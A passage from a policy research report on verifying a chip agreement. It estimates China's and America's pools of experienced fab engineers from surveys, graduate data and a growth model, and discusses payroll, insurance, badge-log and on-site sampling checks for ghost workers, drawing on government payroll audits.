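Shanghai's government claims that the city has more than 1,200 chip companies and nearly 40 percent of the country's chip talent (张, 2026, *2026工博会“国芯展”首秀，上海集成电路产业规模保持强劲增长*). On CCID's total, that would be up to 228,000 people. The official who gave these figures also put Shanghai's share of the industry's revenue at 30 percent. If both shares are right, the average chip worker in Shanghai brings in about a third less revenue than one elsewhere in China, which would be odd for the city where SMIC and Hua Hong have their headquarters. "Talent" may mean only people with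 degrees, or the official, who was speaking at a trade fair, may have been promoting the city. It would be much more useful if Shanghai published a headcount, which the verifier could divide by 0.4 and compare with CCID's total.

Shenzhen's job list has no headcount at all, so it can help to sort people but not to count them.

Adding up city counts also risks counting people twice if they change jobs between surveys. Simon cites a figure from the recruitment company 51job that chip companies hired 236,000 people from other employers in 2021. If that is right, and all of them came from other chip companies, about two in five chip workers changed jobs that year.

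### Counting people instead of jobs

A deeper problem with employer surveys is that a secret fab won't answer them. If the verifier estimates P by asking employers how many engineers they have now, the estimate will leave out the people the verifier is trying to find. Subtracting the known engineers from that estimate will leave a gap of about zero, whether or not a secret fab exists.

The verifier can get around this by using an old count, from before the state had a reason to hide anyone, and adjusting it for people who have since joined or left the pool. CCID's figure for 2021 is therefore still valuable despite its age. Alternatively, the verifier can count people from records that cover them across job changes, such as patents and professional profiles.

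A patent names its inventors and usually the company that applied for it. An engineer who appears on SMIC's etching patents from 2015 to 2022 almost certainly knows etching, and the verifier can look for her name on later patents, papers and conference programmes. But patents mostly come from research departments, so a patent search gives a partial list that favours researchers. An equipment engineer who has kept the same machines running for ten years may not appear on any. Chinese names are also hard to match to individuals, because many people share them and different names can look the same in English spelling.

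Profiles on recruitment sites cover more production staff and give job titles and dates. To turn a count of profiles into a national estimate, the verifier can measure what share of staff a search finds at a company whose headcount is known. Suppose a search finds 1,600 people who say they work in production at SMIC, which reports 16,113. The search has found about one in ten, so 3,000 similar profiles across the country would suggest about 30,000 people. This works only if engineers elsewhere are as likely to post a profile as those at SMIC. Older engineers and staff at state-owned companies may be less likely to post one, and a government could order everyone at a sensitive site to delete their profiles.

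Such an order might leave a trace. A verifier that had saved copies of the profiles each year could see, for example, that forty etch engineers had removed theirs within the same three months. Some people in the pool will never have appeared in any of these records, and estimating how many is a separate statistical problem.

### Who is missing

The published descriptions of the white papers mention companies and educational institutions, but not the research institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or military institutes, some of which make chips for radar and missiles. These institutes probably employ far fewer people than the commercial fabs, but they have people who can run a small production line and are used to secrecy. A state that wanted to staff a hidden fab could start there without taking anyone from a listed company.

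Foreign-owned fabs are a larger group, and it isn't clear whether CCID's surveyors count their staff. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all run plants in China. According to Simon, chips made in China met 16.7 percent of the country's demand in 2021, and Chinese-owned companies supplied only 6.6 percent. If both figures are shares of demand, foreign-owned plants made about 60 percent of the chips made in China, by value.

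If P excludes these engineers but the verifier subtracts them as staff of declared fabs, the gap will be too small, perhaps by thousands, and may even be negative. Leaving them out of both numbers fixes the arithmetic, but the verifier would then miss any engineer who leaves Samsung's plant for a secret fab. It is better to include them in both. Foreign owners would probably cooperate, since their own governments would want the agreement to work.

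The number of engineers from abroad is also uncertain. Cao describes aggressive hiring from the United States and Taiwan. In October 2022, the United States restricted its citizens and green card holders from working in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, and some of them may have left after CCID's last count.

### The same count for the United States

Chinese inspectors would need a P for the United States, where public statistics are better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers and publishes the number of people in each occupation within each industry. Chinese officials already follow American industry data. For example, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部) hosts a Chinese translation of an annual report by the US Semiconductor Industry Association.

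The American tables have the same gap as the Chinese ones. They include a category for technicians who process semiconductors, but fab engineers are spread across electrical, chemical, materials and industrial engineering. Hunt's census figures give a starting point of about 60,000 engineers in semiconductor manufacturing. Companies like Intel and Micron design chips as well as making them, so perhaps half of those engineers worked on processes, equipment or yield. With the same allowances for experience and former engineers as in China, the pool is

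60,000 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 1.2 = 27,000

Less favourable guesses give estimates from about 16,000 to 65,000. On these figures the two countries have pools of similar size, but the uncertainty is too great to say which is larger.

Inspectors would find the same confusion between forecasts and counts. In July 2026 the consultancy McKinsey, the trade group SEMI and the National Science Foundation predicted that the American chip industry could be short of up to 157,000 workers by 2030, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chip worker shortage puts U.S. semiconductor boom on the brink* (2026). They also recommended continued government funding, including for training programmes that the Foundation pays for. Like CCID's partners, the sponsors had an interest in the answer. Their employer survey is better evidence than the forecast. Nearly three-quarters of the companies surveyed reported serious difficulty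 hiring engineers.

American statistics miss a different set of people. TechRadar's *'We just don't see that there's enough technical people in the pipeline'* reports that Samsung and SK Hynix bring in staff from South Korea temporarily. A worker who stays on a Korean payroll may not appear in an American employer survey, even if she spends a year tuning machines in Texas. Visa records would show her, but they aren't public. Some government laboratories also make chips, including Sandia, which works on nuclear weapons. A Chinese verifier would want to count Sandia's engineers just as an American verifier would want to count those at China's military institutes, but neither government would be keen to provide a list.

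## Graduates, training and departures

The central estimate of 35,000 experienced fab engineers is for China at the end of 2021. To update it, a verifier adds the engineers who have since joined the pool and subtracts those who have left. Most of the engineers added are graduates who started work at a fab a few years earlier.

### China's chip colleges

China has had an undergraduate major in chip design since 2003. In 2015 the education ministry and other departments chose 26 universities to build "demonstration" microelectronics colleges, and later added two more. The next big change, according to Wang and Zhang (2025) in the *Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences*, came on 30 December 2020, when the government made integrated-circuit science and engineering a first-level discipline. Until then, the subject came under electronic science and technology. Chinese postgraduate education has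 a little over 110 first-level disciplines, according to Yicai Global. The status lets a university set up a curriculum, hire professors and recruit students under the discipline's name, as Simon explains.

Many universities then opened chip colleges. Tsinghua opened its School of Integrated Circuits in April 2021, and Peking University, Huazhong University of Science and Technology and others opened theirs around the same time. Fudan, in Shanghai, now has a college of integrated circuits and micro-nano electronics. Harbin Engineering University opened a college for chips used in ships and nuclear power as recently as December 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *Focus on the independent research and development of "marine chips"* (2025).

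A new college doesn't always mean new students. Beihang University, in Beijing, renamed its existing microelectronics school in 2020. The college at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics dates from June 2021, but its microelectronics degree began in 2010, according to NUAA's *College of Integrated Circuits* (2025). A verifier who searched for the new discipline would see a surge after 2020, partly because existing programmes had been relabelled. But enrolment has also grown. A student in The Star's *China's orchard of AI, chip grads now ripe for the pickin'* (2025) describes many universities starting chip programmes and expanding admissions during his degree.

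Companies and private schools do some of the training. Shenzhen Technology University opened a college in 2021 alongside a cooperation agreement with SMIC. Nanjing Integrated Circuit University, founded in October 2020, awards certificates instead of degrees and takes its teachers from local chip companies. Private schools sell courses lasting several months for 20,000 to 30,000 yuan. Simon reports that these schools mainly teach chip design and verification (checking a design for errors before a fab makes it), so they add few people to the pool that a verifier is counting. Vocational colleges mostly train technicians, who belong in the pool only if they later become engineers.

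### How many graduates join the industry

The best breakdown of graduates by degree is several years old. JW Insights' *Most Chinese high-education graduates with IC majors turned to work in other industries* (2021) gives figures for all chip-related graduates in 2019 and for the 28 demonstration colleges in 2020.

| Degree | All chip-related graduates, 2019 | Demonstration colleges, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
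| Doctorate | about 12,100, including master's | 511 |
| Master's | (included above) | 3,256 |
| Bachelor's | about 138,700 | 3,643 |
| Below bachelor's | about 49,200 | none listed |
| Total | about 200,000 | 7,410 |

Only 25,800 of the 200,000, or 12.9 percent, joined the chip industry. In 2020 the share was 13.8 percent of about 210,000, or roughly 28,900 people. For a slightly later year, Simon gives 15 to 20 percent of more than 200,000, so perhaps 30,000 to 40,000 people. Internet and computing companies hired many of the others. An industry source quoted in an article on Tsinghua University's website says students still saw better and clearer prospects in AI and big data.

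At the demonstration colleges, 38 percent of graduates went on to further study and 56 percent went to work. JW Insights reports that 4,612 graduates went to work, but with that number the groups add up to 7,860 instead of the stated total of 7,410. The correct number is probably 4,162, which fits both the total and the percentage; two digits were apparently swapped. Further study also means that adding up yearly graduate totals can count the same potential fab worker twice. For example, a student who finishes a bachelor's degree in 2021 and a master's in 2024 appears in the totals for both years.

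The recruitment company 51job, cited by Simon, found that chip companies hired 67,000 people from campuses in 2021, more than twice the number of chip graduates who joined the industry in 2020. Some of the difference may come from how broadly 51job defined the industry, but companies also hire graduates in other subjects. The Japan Times (2023) reported that these graduates were moving into chips after starting salaries doubled.

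That would affect fabs more than design companies, because someone with a degree in chemistry, physics or materials can learn to run an etcher. Wang and Zhang say the new discipline leans towards circuits and systems, and they want universities to rebuild the semiconductor courses in their physics and chemistry departments. A verifier who watched only the chip colleges might therefore see mostly future designers.

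No source gives the share of graduates who go into fabs rather than design, software or packaging. This is the most important missing number for updating the pool.

### From graduate to engineer

Most new graduates start at a fab without having worked in one. The research company ICWise found that more than 60 percent of Chinese chip-engineering students graduate without an internship in the field, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Universities can't easily fix this by buying equipment, because a single new lithography machine can cost $380 million, as Wang and Zhang note. Students therefore have to learn on someone else's machines.

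In a 2023 survey by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, American companies said that engineers new to semiconductors typically need another one to two years of specialised training to become fully productive (Karsten and Koslosky 2026, *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*). They probably need longer before they can help start a fab without senior colleagues. The Chinese chip founder who said that engineers need three to five years of project work had a higher standard in mind than full productivity.

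Training time probably differs between the three jobs, though there are no published figures for each one. A process engineer has only one group of steps to learn, but the results come back slowly. An equipment engineer needs to have seen the faults that happen only once or twice a year. Yield engineers may take longest, because they have to understand how hundreds of steps affect one another. Three years is a reasonable average for the model below.

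New fabs show a similar delay even when they start with experienced people. Rapidus took about three years from its founding to its pilot line, although IBM helped train its engineers. New fabs may also leave traces at nearby universities. In 2007, while setting up a large plant in Dalian, in north-eastern China, Intel talked to the city's technical university about a programme to train engineers.

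This delay gives a verifier some warning. Suppose a state wants a hidden fab to run in 2032 with 250 experienced engineers, all trained for the purpose. They would have to start work at existing fabs by 2029. Those with only a bachelor's degree would have entered university in 2025, and those with a three-year master's degree in 2022. Inspectors at declared fabs could notice 250 more trainees than the fabs' expansion seemed to require, although nobody could tell from a list of first-year students which of them would end up in a secret fab.

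But a state that already has tens of thousands of experienced engineers could move 250 of them to the hidden fab immediately and replace them with graduates. The warning sign would then be a sudden drop in average experience at the declared fabs. If the state took the 250 evenly from nine sites, each would lose about 28, which an inspector might easily mistake for normal turnover.

### Arrivals and departures

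Engineers from abroad may already be experienced when they arrive, so they give no such warning. Simon describes Chinese companies hiring retired or part-time engineers from South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. Some arrivals have been very senior, such as Liang Mong-song, SMIC's co-chief executive, who came from Taiwan. SMIC more than quadrupled his pay when he was about 69, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's top school Tsinghua creates chip college to address severe talent shortage*. One person with his experience might be worth more to a hidden fab than fifty ordinary recruits, which a headcount can't show.

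The flow of engineers from Taiwan, South Korea and the United States to Chinese chipmakers has probably shrunk. Taiwan has tried to stop mainland companies from poaching its engineers, and Simon says the number working on the mainland was falling daily in early 2023. South Korea has prosecuted former Samsung employees. American citizens working for Chinese chipmakers had to leave after the October 2022 restrictions. Simon also says more scientists and engineers are returning to China, but thinks the best Chinese-American ones have mostly stayed in the United States.

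China may now be trying to reverse this. *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan*, by the commercial intelligence firm Strider, interprets the plan as a strategy to recruit scientists and engineers who already work elsewhere. It also says that China's chip industry was short of about 700,000 workers in 2024. That is more people than CCID counted in the whole industry at the end of 2021, so the figure is hard to believe.

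Engineers who retire in China stay in the pool, since companies' interest in retired Korean and Japanese engineers suggests that retirees remain useful. A retired engineer should leave the count only when she dies, emigrates, or has been out of the field so long that she would need retraining.

The same applies to people who change careers. When chip-manufacturing engineers in Taiwan change jobs, only about half stay in the industry, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency. If Chinese engineers behave similarly, the number of former chip engineers grows every year. They are also harder to track than current staff, since a verifier may have no record of them after they leave the industry.

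Redundancies can move many people into that group at once. Karsten and Koslosky describe an industry that hires in booms and cuts staff in downturns. If a fab dismissed 400 experienced engineers, the pool P would stay the same, but the number at declared fabs would fall by 400 and the unexplained gap would rise by 400 until the verifier found out where they had gone. A state could use a real downturn as cover for moving some of them to a secret site. Inspectors would therefore want a fab to name the people it was dismissing, ideally before they left.

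Foreign students and visas matter more for the United States. International students earned six in ten of the advanced degrees in chip-related engineering and computer science in 2024, according to Karsten and Koslosky, and 22 percent of the industry's engineers and software developers were not American citizens in 2022. A change in visa rules could therefore shrink the American pool of chip engineers within a few years. A Chinese verifier should also be careful with training figures. More than 900 people completed a ten-day course for technicians in Arizona, but many of those who answered a survey were still looking for work.

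### A five-year model

The yearly update is

Pₜ = (1 − q)Pₜ₋₁ + r × f × Eₜ₋₃ + A

Pₜ is the pool at the end of year t, and q is the share of the previous year's pool that drops out. E is the number of graduates who join the chip industry. The model uses the value of E from three years earlier because graduates take three years to become experienced. A share f of them become process, equipment or yield engineers, and a share r of those stay for the three years. A is the number of experienced engineers who arrive from abroad.

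For 2019 and 2020, E is 25,800 and 28,900. The model uses 35,000 for 2022, the middle of Simon's range, and assumes 30,000 for 2021 and 35,000 for 2023. The other inputs are assumptions:

- One in ten graduates who join the industry enters one of the three fab jobs (f = 0.10).
- Four in five of these stay long enough to become experienced (r = 0.80).
- Arrivals from abroad are 200 a year.
- The pool loses 3 percent a year. This would be about right if 5 percent of engineers left fab work each year, half of them eventually lost their skills, and another 0.5 percent died or emigrated.

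| Year | Newly experienced | Arrivals | Losses | Pool at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | | | 35,000 |
| 2022 | 2,060 | 200 | 1,050 | 36,210 |
| 2023 | 2,310 | 200 | 1,090 | 37,630 |
| 2024 | 2,400 | 200 | 1,130 | 39,100 |
| 2025 | 2,800 | 200 | 1,170 | 40,930 |
| 2026 | 2,800 | 200 | 1,230 | 42,700 |

The pool grows by 22 percent in five years, but this result depends heavily on f, the share of graduates joining the industry who go into the three fab jobs. If f is 12 percent instead of 10 percent, the pool in 2026 is about 45,000. The extra 2,300 engineers are nine times as many as the smaller hidden fab needs. Yet the share of all graduates in chip-related subjects who take these jobs rises only from about 15 in every thousand to 18, a difference that no survey of graduates is likely to measure reliably. If f is between 5 and 15 percent, the pool could be anywhere from about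 36,800 to 48,600.

The loss rate also matters. Raising it from 3 to 5 percent removes about 3,400 people by 2026. The number of arrivals matters less, since doubling it adds fewer than 1,000.

Two figures suggest that the model's inflow is too low. 51job put the number of campus recruits at 67,000, and staff at the listed companies that Li studied grew by 17.5 percent in 2021. If the number of fab engineers grew that quickly, China gained about 5,800 of them that year, compared with the 3,000 recruits in the model.

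Doubling each year's recruits would raise the 2026 pool to 54,400. But it would also mean that more of the engineers working in 2021 were beginners, so the starting pool should have been smaller, which lowers the result to about 47,000. The two errors partly cancel because a beginner whom the verifier wrongly counted as experienced in 2021 would probably have become experienced soon afterwards.

A verifier also has to use the same definition of experience throughout. If the starting count in 2021 includes only people with five years in a fab, but the yearly updates add people after three, the verifier never counts anyone who joined in 2017 or 2018. They had too little experience for the starting count and joined too early for the updates. At roughly 2,000 people a year, that mistake alone would leave about 4,000 engineers out of the count.

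### What admission lists and employment reports reveal

Chinese universities publish a lot about individual students. Each year Peking University's School of Integrated Circuits posts a list of the people it plans to admit to doctoral study. The list has 20 names for 2024, 26 for 2025 and 21 for 2026. Of these 67 people, 17 were moving up from a master's degree at the university. The lists also give each student's scores and show whether the student is bound to an employer, and none of the 67 is. If a later list showed a dozen students bound to employers, a verifier would want to know which employers.

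These lists probably don't cover the full intake. An undated admission plan from Peking University gives the school 88 doctoral places, of which the university expected to fill 78 with students recommended by their universities, who skip the usual entrance exam. The published lists probably leave out most of those students. The school also teaches on two campuses, in Beijing and Shenzhen, and the lists may cover only one. If the real intake in 2026 is about 88, that year's list shows less than a quarter of it. The fall from 26 names to 21 is therefore very weak evidence of how many chip researchers the university is training.

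The Peking lists also don't show who is learning to make chips. Manufacturing processes belong mainly to one of the school's four research fields, micro-nano electronics, which had 18 doctoral supervisors in 2025. The other three are circuit design, tiny sensors and similar devices, and design software. Other universities publish more detail. Sun Yat-sen University's master's list for 2026 gives each student's research field, and its doctoral results for 2025 name the supervisor. Nantong University's master's catalogue for 2026 lists manufacturing as a separate field but doesn't say how many of its 26 places are for it. Those places are also split between an academic degree and a professional one with different subject codes, so a verifier who searched only for the new discipline's code would miss 12 of them.

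University employment reports describe what graduates do after their degrees. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *2021年毕业生就业质量报告* (2021) covers 8,993 graduates and reports that more than 65 percent of those with bachelor's degrees went on to further study. Of the graduates who took jobs, about 22 percent went to major central state-owned companies or important research institutes. Such figures can show whether more graduates are going to state employers. But they cover the whole university, so they don't distinguish a future etch engineer from a civil engineer who joined a railway company. A verifier would need the same figures by department and employer, which universities collect but may not publish.

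If universities stopped publishing their lists of new students, the estimate of the pool would get worse gradually. The students on Peking University's 2026 list will probably finish around 2031 and become experienced engineers around 2034. Master's students who start in 2026 could be experienced by about 2032. A verifier that had saved the old lists could keep using them until those students became experienced, and could find some of the later students through their theses and papers. It would first lose the yearly count of new students, which gives the earliest sign that a university is suddenly training many more process engineers.

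A university might also stop publishing for ordinary reasons, such as a new privacy rule. People would notice if the whole list disappeared, so a state that wanted to hide a group of students would probably leave the list up, and could omit 30 names. A verifier could compare the number of names with the number of planned places, but at Peking University the undated plan has over 60 more places than there are names on any of the three lists, apparently for innocent reasons. The verifier would have to learn how large this difference is in a normal year before it could tell that another 30 students were missing.

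## Checking the staff that declared factories report

The graduate figures help a verifier estimate P, the experienced pool, but the initial figure for D, the number of experienced engineers at declared fabs, comes from the state. A state with a secret fab gains by overstating D. Suppose it has moved 250 engineers there. Taking them off the staff lists of its declared fabs would widen the unexplained gap by 250, while keeping them on as ghost workers, people listed as employed at a site who don't work there, would leave the gap unchanged.

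A state would understate its staff for a different reason, to hide extra production at a declared site. It might run a night shift on a line it has reported as closed and leave the 100 engineers on that shift off the list. This would make D too low and raise the gap by 100, which would draw attention to the state. Inspectors should still check for staff who are missing from the list, as well as for names that don't belong to real staff.

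A state can pad a factory's staff list with invented people, real engineers who work elsewhere, or technicians described as engineers. Invented people tend to lack a history, such as a degree or an earlier employer. Real engineers working at a secret fab have a genuine history and pay slips, but they are absent from the declared factory. Technicians do work at the declared factory and have valid papers, so an inspector has to ask them about the work.

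### Payroll, tax and wage records

Payroll and income tax records show that an employer paid a named person. They are good for exposing invented employees, because each one needs a tax number and a bank account. Nigeria's federal government found about 45,000 ghost workers by linking its payroll to bank verification numbers, according to a former finance minister quoted in *FG uncovered 45,000 ‘ghost workers’ with BVN integration* (Azubuike, 2026). But the records don't show where a person actually works. If the engineer on loan keeps drawing her salary from the declared fab, her tax records will be accurate but will still suggest that she works there.

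Chinese tax records also contain ghost employees for reasons unrelated to chips. Around the start of 2019, the tax authority launched an app that showed people their own income records. Some found that companies they had never worked for were reporting wages in their names, often to inflate costs and pay less tax. An inspector could ask an engineer to open the app and show who has been paying her, which would at least reveal any second employer.

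In the United States, most employers file a report every quarter with their state's unemployment-insurance agency, listing each worker's name, Social Security number and wages. Chinese inspectors could use these reports to confirm that Intel had paid the people on its Arizona staff list. But most states don't ask for the worker's occupation, so inspectors couldn't tell an etch engineer from an accountant. The reports also leave out independent contractors. Each state keeps its own records, so following someone who moved from Oregon to Texas would require both states to cooperate.

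### Chinese social insurance

Chinese employers pay into pension, medical and other insurance funds for their staff. *关于在企业年报中增加社保和统计事项有关问题的通知* (2016), a notice by three Chinese government agencies, requires companies to publish the types of insurance they pay for and the number of people insured (the insured headcount). Companies can choose whether to publish the amount they paid, any arrears, and the wages used to calculate the payments. Those wages would have helped distinguish engineers from operators, who earn less.

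Companies file these figures between 1 January and 30 June of the following year, according to the city of Xinyang's *企业数据填报“一件事”操作指南* (2026). A verifier might therefore be relying on a headcount up to 18 months old. In Shanghai, the tax and labour offices supply the number of insured staff for the form, and the company then confirms or changes it (Shanghai Market Supervision Bureau and colleagues, 2023, *关于提升企业年报“多报合一”智能化便利化水平的意见*). Inspectors could ask for both the offices' number and the company's. A company that had added 250 people to the official figure should be able to explain why.

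The insured headcount is a company-wide total with no breakdown by job, and it often differs from the number of people at work. Labour-dispatch agencies employ some of the fab's workers and pay their insurance. Chinese rules limit dispatched workers to 10 percent of a company's workforce, but a company can get around the limit by calling the arrangement outsourcing. Other staff live in a city where the company has no office, so an agent there pays their insurance under its own name. Some people also pay an agent to list them as employees, because years of insurance payments in a city can help them qualify to buy a home there. Retired engineers who return to work usually don't appear in the headcount, because they already draw a pension.

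Suppose a fab gives inspectors a list of 2,000 staff, but its insured headcount is 1,700. The fab says that of the 300 people missing from the insured headcount, 180 come from dispatch agencies, 70 are insured through agents in other cities, 30 are retired or foreign, and 20 joined after the end of the year. This is plausible, but 300 is more than the 250 experienced engineers in the smaller hidden fab, so the inspectors should ask for evidence of each group.

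Evidence about dispatched workers may already exist. Pingdingshan's human resources bureau (2022), in *关于开展2021年度全市劳务派遣单位经营情况报告核验工作的通知*, told the city's labour dispatch agencies to report how many workers they had sent out, where, for how long and in which posts. Inspectors could compare such a report with the fab's staff list. In *企业基本情况* (2025), a labour ministry survey form, companies count dispatched workers separately from their own staff and give the total hours everyone worked. If the company reported it honestly, that total could help inspectors account for engineers who split their week between two sites.

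### Reaching Chinese company data from abroad

Chinese company data have become harder to access from abroad. Two 2021 laws, on data security and personal information, set conditions for sending data out of the country. In 2023, Wind, a large Chinese financial data provider, restricted some foreign clients' access to company registration data. That April, the academic database CNKI suspended foreign subscribers' access to some collections, including dissertations and statistical yearbooks. Foreign users have also had trouble opening the commercial websites that collect companies' annual reports.

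Sending someone to look things up inside China has also become riskier. In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for its clients, and detained five local employees. A revised counter-espionage law that took effect that July covers documents and data related to national security but does not clearly define them. A researcher who collected the insured headcounts of chip companies could reasonably worry that the law applies to that data.

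Large listed chipmakers still publish accounts, and SMIC's are available in English because its shares trade in Hong Kong. The restrictions matter more for small private companies, and a state might register a secret fab or its suppliers as companies of this kind. A verifier should save whatever it can still download. An agreement could also list the company reports that each side must keep available to the other.

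### Badge logs and certificates

Unlike payroll records, badge logs give some evidence of where a person was. Fabs record who passes through their gates, and many also record who enters the cleanroom. If an engineer's badge hasn't opened a door for three months, she is on long leave or works somewhere else. But someone else can carry her badge, and the fab controls the database. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) lists doctored logs as a way to deceive inspectors at data centres, and a fab could doctor its logs too. Some genuine engineers also rarely enter the cleanroom, because they can study measurements and change recipes from a desk.

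A state could fake one log fairly easily, but it would be harder to make several agree. When an engineer changes a recipe or takes an etcher out of service, the factory's software records her user name and the time. An inspector could pick twenty engineers and check whether each was in the building when she was supposedly adjusting a machine. A state with good programmers could generate matching entries for staff who don't really work there, but it would have to keep doing so for years. Recipes are trade secrets, so the factory's operator would want to hide them and show only names and times.

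Training and safety certificates show that someone once learned a particular job, but not where that person works now. China requires government certificates for some dangerous work, such as work on high-voltage equipment, but these mostly go to technicians. Certificates from machine makers are more useful for the count, because a course on one model of etcher suggests that the person works on etchers, and a foreign maker keeps its own copy of the attendance list.

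### An on-site headcount

A headcount checks whether people are where the list puts them. Wasil and colleagues discuss inspections of chip fabs, including permanent monitoring, but they cover only the building, its machines and its chips, and give no method for checking staff. In 2025 the South African government told its departments to confirm the physical presence of every person on their payrolls, including interns and advisers, and had the head of each department sign the result (Parliament of South Africa, 2025). Those departments checked their own staff, whereas at a fab the inspectors would have to do the check.

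The company should hand over its staff list before it knows the date of the visit. The inspectors then pick names at random, using a method that neither side can control, such as rolling dice in front of both. For each name, the company must immediately say whether the person is in the building, at home between shifts, on leave or travelling. If it had until the evening to answer, it could bring the missing engineers back from a secret fab an hour's drive away.

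The inspectors would need to stay for about a week to see every crew. Only about one in five of the people who fill round-the-clock posts is at work at any moment, so an inspector who came for a single afternoon would miss most of them because they were off shift.

When the inspectors find an engineer, they compare her face with her identity card and record a fingerprint, so that the company can't present her under another name at the next fab. Then they ask her to describe the last fault she dealt with, preferably beside the machine. An impostor might have a good story ready, and so might a technician whom the company has falsely listed as an engineer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), writing about AI developers and data centres in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider interviews simple to set up but are unsure how well they work, because so much depends on how well people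 lie. An inspector who has worked in a fab would be more likely to notice a false answer.

### How many names to check

Suppose 5 percent of the names on a list are ghosts. A name picked at random is genuine with probability 0.95, so the chance that n random names are all genuine is about 0.95ⁿ. For 59 names,

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

Fifty-nine checks find at least one ghost about 95 percent of the time. The length of the list hardly matters, as long as it is much longer than the sample.

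If declared fabs list 6,000 engineers, 5 percent is 300 people, more than the smaller hidden fab needs, so inspectors who check 59 names and find no ghosts can't confidently rule that fab out. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 50 ghosts among the 6,000, they would need to check about 350 names.

Finding ghosts also takes a smaller sample than counting them. If the list has 250 ghosts, a sample of 59 would contain two or three on average, but an estimate of the number of ghosts from that sample would have a standard error of about 160. A sample of 1,000 would cut the error to about 35.

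The inspectors could also check everyone. Checking 6,000 engineers for ten minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or two and a half weeks for ten inspectors working 40 hours a week. That isn't much for an agreement of this importance. But a check that lasts weeks gives the state time to move people between sites, so a surprise sample is still worth doing first.

### Absences and false alarms

The reasoning so far assumes that every genuine engineer turns up, but some will be ill, on holiday, on parental leave, or visiting a supplier. Suppose 15 percent of genuine staff are away during the week of the visit. In a sample of 59, about nine people would be missing at an honest fab, and about eleven at a fab where 5 percent of the names are ghosts. Chance alone often changes the result by three, so inspectors can't learn much from the number missing.

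Inspectors have to follow up each absence. If someone is on leave, they can ask for the approval, which should predate the visit, and meet her when she returns. Someone who is away meeting a supplier should have tickets, and the supplier can confirm the meeting. Someone who resigned last week should have a resignation letter and perhaps a new employer. The company might claim that a ghost employee is on a year's training course, so when an absence is long, inspectors should visit the place where she is supposed to be.

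A few cases involving genuine staff will stay unresolved, because the person has quit without leaving an address or is too ill to meet a foreign inspector. If this happens with 1 percent of genuine staff, and the company can never produce a ghost, the chances of an alarm are as follows.

| Names checked | Unresolved cases that trigger an alarm | Chance of an alarm with no ghosts | Chance of an alarm with 5% ghosts |
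|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1 or more | 45% | 97% |
| 59 | 2 or more | 12% | 87% |
| 150 | 5 or more | 2% | 95% |

Inspectors who treated one unresolved name as evidence of cheating would accuse an honest fab almost half the time. Checking 150 names fixes most of the problem. The 1 percent rate of unresolved names at honest fabs is a guess, and inspectors could replace it with a measured rate after visiting a few fabs that neither side suspects.

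### What audits of public payrolls have found

Governments have often checked their own payrolls for ghost workers, mostly to stop theft. In a 2023 audit in Uganda, one of the better documented cases, staff of 367 public bodies had to appear with their documents. The Independent's *Special audit reveals payment of UGX 53b to non-existent gov't workers* gives the results. The shares here assume that the groups don't overlap.

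| Result | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully verified | 358,753 | 91.0% |
| Partly verified, with some documents missing | 25,439 | 6.5% |
| Appeared but did not meet the requirements | 2,067 | 0.5% |
| Dead, retired or absconded | 6,307 | 1.6% |
| Non-existent | 1,818 | 0.5% |

The auditors rejected about 2.6 percent of the names. More than twice as many people had incomplete papers, and the auditors left them on the payroll for the time being. Another 7,744 people had all their documents but weren't on the payroll. These omissions offset three-quarters of the rejected names, so the total was almost right even though thousands of entries were wrong. Inspectors at a fab should therefore check names even when the total looks correct.

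Initial lists of suspected ghost workers can shrink considerably. In November 2025, South Africa's finance minister announced 8,854 high-risk cases, which officials had found by comparing payroll, population and tax data (The Mercury, 2025). The government then revised its tests so that administrative errors would flag fewer genuine employees, and by February 2026 the number was 4,323 (Daily Dispatch, 2026). *Probe flags over 4K 'ghosts' drawing state salaries* (Mzekandaba, 2026) gives the same number in October, still as suspicious cases. In Ghana, a larger share of the initial suspicions seems to have been correct. A review found 67,311 ghost workers after officials had first suspected more than 81,000, according to *Ghana uncovers more than 67,000 'ghost workers' on government payroll* (TRT Afrika, 2025).

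The people who keep the records may be part of the fraud. Auditors in the Democratic Republic of the Congo found 145,604 people paid on fabricated identification numbers and blamed 961 payroll officers for organising the fraud, according to OCCRP's *DR Congo Exposes Tens of Thousands of Ghost Workers Across Government Ministries* (2023). Sharma, writing for a human resources trade site, reports about 7,000 ghost workers among 375,000 contract and outsourced staff in an Indian state, with recruitment agencies colluding. If Sharma is right, a dispatch agency's report does little to confirm the staff list of a fab it works with.

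The United States paid the salaries of many Afghan soldiers and spent $64.8 million on a personnel system meant to reduce fraud, but the system didn't solve the problem. *DOD'S Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022), by the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR), examined 175,195 records and found 7,100 duplicate national identity numbers and a man listed as joining the army in 2050. The system was supposed to check people against a database of fingerprints and other biometric data, but the DoD Office of Inspector General reported that the two weren't linked and that staff typed in the biometric numbers by hand. American officials told SIGAR that the Afghan finance ministry could change the payment data without anyone noticing, as long as the total stayed the same.

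Counting only people with validated biometrics still greatly reduced the reported strength of Afghan forces. It was 272,465 in May 2019, 41,777 (13 percent) fewer than about a year earlier, according to SATP, a database on conflict in South Asia. Some of the missing people were probably real soldiers who hadn't enrolled yet, so the drop isn't an estimate of the number of ghost soldiers.

Most of these ghosts were on the payroll so that somebody could collect a salary, and many were not real people. A state hiding a fab would use real engineers with valid papers, which database checks are bad at finding. China's campaign of 2013–14 is a closer comparison. It removed 162,629 "phantom staff" from government payrolls, including 55,793 in Hebei province who were paid but never worked (China Daily's *China removes 160,000 phantom staff on payroll*, 2014). The HKUST IEMS, a research institute in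 Hong Kong, describes the people removed as having left their posts, some of them at state-controlled financial companies and universities. Officials reported no cases in Shanghai, which is hard to believe of a city that size and suggests that officials in some places checked less carefully than in others.

### Matching records without handing over names

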